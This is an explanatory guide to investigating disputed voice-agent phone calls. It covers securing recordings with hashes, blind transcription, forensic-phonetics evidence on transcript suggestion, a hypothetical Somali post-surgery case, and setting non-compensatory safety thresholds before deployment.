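The usual way to check that a copy of a recording matches the original is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single bit of the recording produces a completely different string, so if the investigator's copy gives the same string as the original did, the two files are the same.

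The operator's software should calculate the recording's hash as soon as the call ends and store it where the operator can't edit it, such as with an outside auditor. The log, the instructions and the tool calls need hashes as well. Converting a recording to another format changes its hash, so the investigator should leave the original unchanged and work on a copy.

A hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash. If the operator first did so a week after the complaint, the hash can't rule out an edit during that week. In that case, the investigator can compare the recording's length with the phone company's record of the call, check the agent's channel against its intended text, and listen for sudden jumps in the background noise. These checks may expose a clumsy edit, but a hash from the day of the call would be stronger evidence that the recording is unaltered.

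### The order of work

1. **Secure the files.** A case manager stops any deletion, collects the items in the table and checks the hashes. This person may read the log, and so takes no part in the listening.
2. **Listen without the transcript.** An investigator who speaks the dialect plays the whole call and notes what the caller wanted, what the agent promised and which passages are unclear.
3. **Transcribe twice.** Two other speakers of the dialect separately write down the disputed passage and a minute on either side. They don't know what the complaint is about, and they mark anything they can't make out.
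4. **Compare the two versions.** The case manager saves both before anyone discusses them. If the transcribers still disagree after listening again, the finding for that passage is "unclear".
5. **Open the log.** Only now does the investigator compare the human version with the machine transcript, the tool calls and the agent's text.
6. **Place the fault.** The investigator follows the call from the caller's words to the agent's reply and looks for the first point where they part.

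| Fault | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Hearing | The caller said "cancel", and the agent worked from "confirm" |
| Reasoning | The agent had "cancel", and decided to confirm |
| Action | The agent decided to cancel, but the command was missing, wrong or unsuccessful |
| Speaking | The agent cancelled the right appointment, but the caller heard the wrong date or only half the sentence |

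A call can have several faults, and an early one often causes the rest. In a speech-to-speech system, hearing and reasoning faults may be impossible to separate because the model leaves no text of what it heard. If the agent read the request back correctly before handling it wrongly, the fault was probably in its reasoning. Without such a clue, the report should give the fault as "hearing or reasoning".

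The log comes late in this order because an investigator can always read a transcript after listening, but can't listen afresh after reading one.

### What a suggested phrase does to a listener

The best evidence for this comes from forensic phonetics, the study of speech in criminal cases. In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, the linguist Helen Fraser used a minute of very poor covert audio from a murder trial. First, 76 native English speakers wrote down what they could hear. Fraser then gave 37 of them a made-up phrase, "Adelaide bank account", and asked whether they could find it in the recording. The other 39 got "At the start we made a pact", a line from the police transcript that had helped secure the conviction and that earlier research had found to be wrong.

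| Suggested phrase | Wrote it before the suggestion | Heard it afterwards, in the expected place |
|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 |

Of the 37 people who heard the made-up phrase, 25 said they definitely heard it. The phrase loosely fitted the sounds, and 19 people had written "bank account" without help. The police phrase fitted badly, but more than a quarter of the people given it heard it.

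The suggestion also affected a different part of the recording. Only 3% of listeners wrote "bank" there at first, but 37% of those who tried again after seeing "Adelaide bank account" did. Several said they could hear more now that they knew the subject. An investigator who knows only that a call is "the refund complaint" may therefore hear refunds in unclear passages.

Fraser and Kinoshita tested whether a second, better suggestion protects listeners. They used a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand, in which a young man reported finding his family dead. Years later, a police officer thought that four seconds of heavy breathing contained the words "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this. The jury at his retrial never heard the passage and acquitted him.

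None of the 50 students in the experiment heard "I shot the prick" unprompted, but about half accepted it when the researchers suggested it. The researchers had first suggested a more plausible phrase, "I can't breathe", to half of the students, and 84% of them accepted it. Moments later, about half of this group accepted "I shot the prick" instead. Playing a disputed passage to a manager with the caller's and operator's versions side by side is therefore a poor way to choose between them.

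The order of the suggestions may also matter. Only 68% of students accepted "I can't breathe" when it came second, and Fraser and Kinoshita suggest that the false phrase had distracted them. But each group had 25 students, so the difference is only four people and could easily be chance.

Warning people doesn't fully undo the effect. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, 2011) summarises an earlier experiment with 190 people and the same emergency call. About 30% of the group given the incriminating phrase heard it, and around half of those still heard it after learning that the experts had rejected it. In the other group, 14% heard the phrase even though they first learned of it from an account of the experts rejecting it. An on-screen warning to reviewers that machine transcripts contain errors is unlikely to work much better.

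### Whether this applies to an ordinary call

Most voice-agent calls are far clearer than a covert police recording or four seconds of breathing, but people seldom dispute the clear passages. A recogniser's errors also tend to sound like the real words, as "Adelaide bank account" did, which probably makes them persuasive.

There is still little direct evidence on how machine transcripts affect listeners. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry into court transcripts, Harrington reports an experiment in which people were asked to find and correct a speech recogniser's errors. In one passage the speaker said "But yeah, no" and the transcript had "Yeah I know". Only 40% of participants corrected it. Harrington gives no comparison with people who transcribed the passage from scratch, so some of those who left the error in may simply have been careless or found the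 words hard to hear. Harrington and colleagues call for more tests of whether machine transcripts sway listeners.

Fraser, who campaigns to change the law on police transcripts, led or co-led all three courtroom experiments. Independent repeats would be useful, particularly on phone calls and in languages other than English. Still, a change from one listener in 76 to 37 out of 37 is hard to dismiss, and keeping the transcript closed for an hour takes almost no effort.

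Lawyers instead object that courts already have safeguards. Judges tell jurors to trust their own ears, lawyers on both sides check the transcript, and a judge may listen personally to a disputed part. Fraser and Kinoshita reply that jurors, lawyers and judges can all hear words because a transcript suggested them, and may then feel confident in what they heard. A supervisor whom an operator asks to "check the transcript against the audio" can be misled in the same way.

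A transcript can still help listeners. In the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Fraser compares a reliable transcript to television subtitles, which help people hear what is really there, and recommends always playing the audio with it. A listener who starts without a transcript may miss a word that the recogniser got right. The investigator should therefore return to the audio after opening the log, and record what changed and why. If anyone heard a word only after reading it, the investigator should note that in the report.

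### What forensic transcribers do

Experts work in roughly the order given here. According to Harrington, they generally start with no information about the case, write several drafts, and bring in relevant facts only later. Nearly all involve at least two transcribers where they can. Harrington also wants transcribers to know the dialect, use good headphones, take breaks and have their skills tested regularly. The UK's forensic regulator doesn't yet require any of this.

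Harrington gives an example of how knowledge of a case can mislead listeners. Police believed that two people on a recording were discussing weights of drugs, but an independent transcript showed that they were discussing how much they could lift at the gym.

Transcribing indistinct audio can take 60 to 100 times its length, so a 30-second passage would take 30 to 50 minutes and a five-minute call five to just over eight hours. For most complaints, it makes sense to transcribe the disputed passage carefully and the rest quickly.

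Whoever decides the complaint should listen to the recording in conditions similar to those the transcribers had. A manager who plays it through a laptop in a meeting room may not hear what they heard, and may rely on the transcript instead.

### A Somali patient after surgery, with the recording

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, uses a hypothetical Somali-language follow-up after surgery in which a system misses a warning sign. All other details of the case below are invented, including the recogniser's mistake.

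Five days after a woman's hernia operation, a clinic's cascaded agent rings her and asks about her wound. She answers that there has been pus in it since yesterday. The Somali for pus is *malax*, but the recogniser writes *malab*, which means honey. Some people put honey on wounds, so the sentence makes sense. The agent tells her to keep the dressing clean and dry, and enters "no concerns" in her file. Three days later she is in hospital with a serious infection. Her family complains that she reported the pus, and the clinic cites the transcript, which records the word as honey.

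The recording's hash matches the one from the day of the call. Two Somali speakers who know nothing about the complaint transcribe the passage. Both write *malax*, though one marks the word as slightly uncertain because a child is crying in the background. The investigator then opens the log and finds that the recogniser's first choice was *malab* and its second was *malax*. The language model received only the first choice, so the first error occurred in speech recognition.

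The second fault is that the agent didn't ask about fever or discharge from the wound, although its instructions told it to ask every patient about both. Reading *malab*, the model had no reason to suspect an infection, but it still should have asked. This was a fault in reasoning, and better speech recognition wouldn't have fixed it.

The agent's text also includes advice to come in at once if the wound gets worse. On the telephone-side recording, the woman says goodbye and hangs up before that sentence begins. The investigator can therefore report that she mentioned pus, that the recogniser changed the word, that the agent left out two required questions, and that she never heard the advice.

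### The same call without the recording

Now imagine that the clinic had deleted the audio. The investigator still has the text, the tool calls, the times and the hospital's notes.

The agent's intended text contains no question about fever or discharge, so the finding of a reasoning fault stands. The tool call shows that the agent entered "no concerns". The phone company's record shows that the call ended two seconds into the agent's final 15-second message. The advice was in the last sentence of that message, so she can't have heard it. The clinic can act on these serious findings without knowing which word she used.

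According to the hospital's notes, she said on admission that the pus had begun four days earlier. This fits her account, and it carries some weight because she said it before anybody complained. But she might still not have mentioned the pus to the agent, since the notes only show when it began.

The investigator could have several Somali speakers say a similar sentence to the same version of the recogniser. If the recogniser often writes *malab* for *malax*, the mistake she describes is realistic, but that doesn't prove it happened on her call.

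Investigators can report that her account is plausible and fits the other evidence. They shouldn't state as fact that she said "pus" or "honey", or that the recogniser made a mistake. Above all, they shouldn't conclude that she failed to report a symptom, since the disputed word is the only evidence for that.

### What text alone can support

| What survives | What it can show | What it can't show |
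|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and the replies to them | What the agent did, and when | That the caller asked for it |
| The agent's intended text | Which questions it prepared, and which it left out | That the caller heard all of it |
| Repeated corrections by the caller | That the agent and the caller were probably at odds | What the caller wanted instead |
| Later contact with the caller | What the caller believed had happened | The words either side used on the call |

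The agent's text is this useful only if it really is the text the model wrote, and not a transcript of its speech.

Repeated corrections are among the more reliable signs of a misunderstanding because they don't depend on one word. If a caller's answers to three confirmation questions in a row begin with "no", and the agent asks again each time, communication had almost certainly failed, even if the rest of each answer is gibberish in the transcript. A single "no" is much weaker evidence, since the recogniser may have inserted it by mistake.

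Later contact from the caller is most useful as evidence when it doesn't pass through the same recogniser. For example, a text message sent ten minutes after the call, asking why the appointment is still booked, is good evidence that the caller wanted to cancel it. Investigators should ask callers what they remember before showing them the transcript, because reading it might influence their memory.

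Several kinds of finding need the sound, and an investigator without it should withhold them:

- the exact words of a promise, a refusal or an amount, unless another record confirms them
- that the caller consented, when the only evidence is a transcribed "yes"
- that the caller never mentioned something, since the recogniser may have left it out
- that the caller was calm, alone or free to speak
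- that the caller misspoke, when the recogniser could equally have misheard

"We can't establish what the caller said" is a proper finding, and the caller can still get a remedy. If the operator chose to delete the audio and the disputed sum is small, refunding the money is fairer than treating the operator's own transcript as proof.

### Critical failures that a good average can't offset

The clinic still has to decide whether the agent should keep calling patients. If the agent has handled 99% of its calls well, a manager may see one infection as an unlucky exception. Hussein proposes a way to decide such questions before the agent goes into service.

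The proposal covers everything from the patient's words to what the patient does next, in six areas: recognising medically important speech, preserving its meaning, fitting the advice to local care, spotting danger and reaching a person who can help, making spoken advice easy to understand and act on, and governing the whole system. The clinic first specifies the agent's purpose. Clinicians then decide which failures are critical, and the clinic gathers evidence in each area. Finally, the clinic sets safety conditions that Hussein calls "non-compensatory", meaning that a good result elsewhere can't make up for failing one.

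In a hypothetical test of 1,000 follow-up calls, 20 patients report a warning sign. The agent misses eight of the 20 warnings and handles the other 980 calls perfectly. It therefore handles 99.2% of calls correctly, which would satisfy almost any target for the average, but catches only 60% of the warnings. If the clinic had required it to catch at least 19 of the 20, the agent would not be put into use.

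Tests have found gaps of this kind. *AI Caretaker* describes a voice-activated prototype for people with dementia that transcribed speech with an average accuracy of 94.6%. It detected 26 of 30 clear emergencies, and nearly half of its transcription errors were missing keywords. *Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* cites a pilot of a chatbot for patients after surgery that failed to adequately label three of ten potentially urgent problems, two of which involved possible blood clots and infected wounds.

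Critical failures are harder to excuse afterwards if the clinic has listed them in advance. If the list includes "a patient reports pus and no nurse learns of it that day", the woman's call counts as a critical failure whether the agent misheard her or reasoned badly. Without the recording, the clinic couldn't be sure that she reported pus, but it could suspend the agent while Somali speakers made scripted test calls.

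An unsafe agent can meet a strict pass mark if the test is small. An agent that misses one warning in ten has a 35% chance of catching every warning in a test with ten, and a 12% chance in a test with 20. The clinic therefore has to set the number of cases as well as the pass mark.

A condition can also be too strict. If the clinic has no Somali-speaking nurse and would otherwise make no call, an agent that catches 60% of warnings may be better than nothing, provided patients don't take its call as reassurance. Hussein sets no universal thresholds, so each clinic would have to decide how strict to be for its own patients. The proposal is untested, and Hussein says its effect on patients still needs study.
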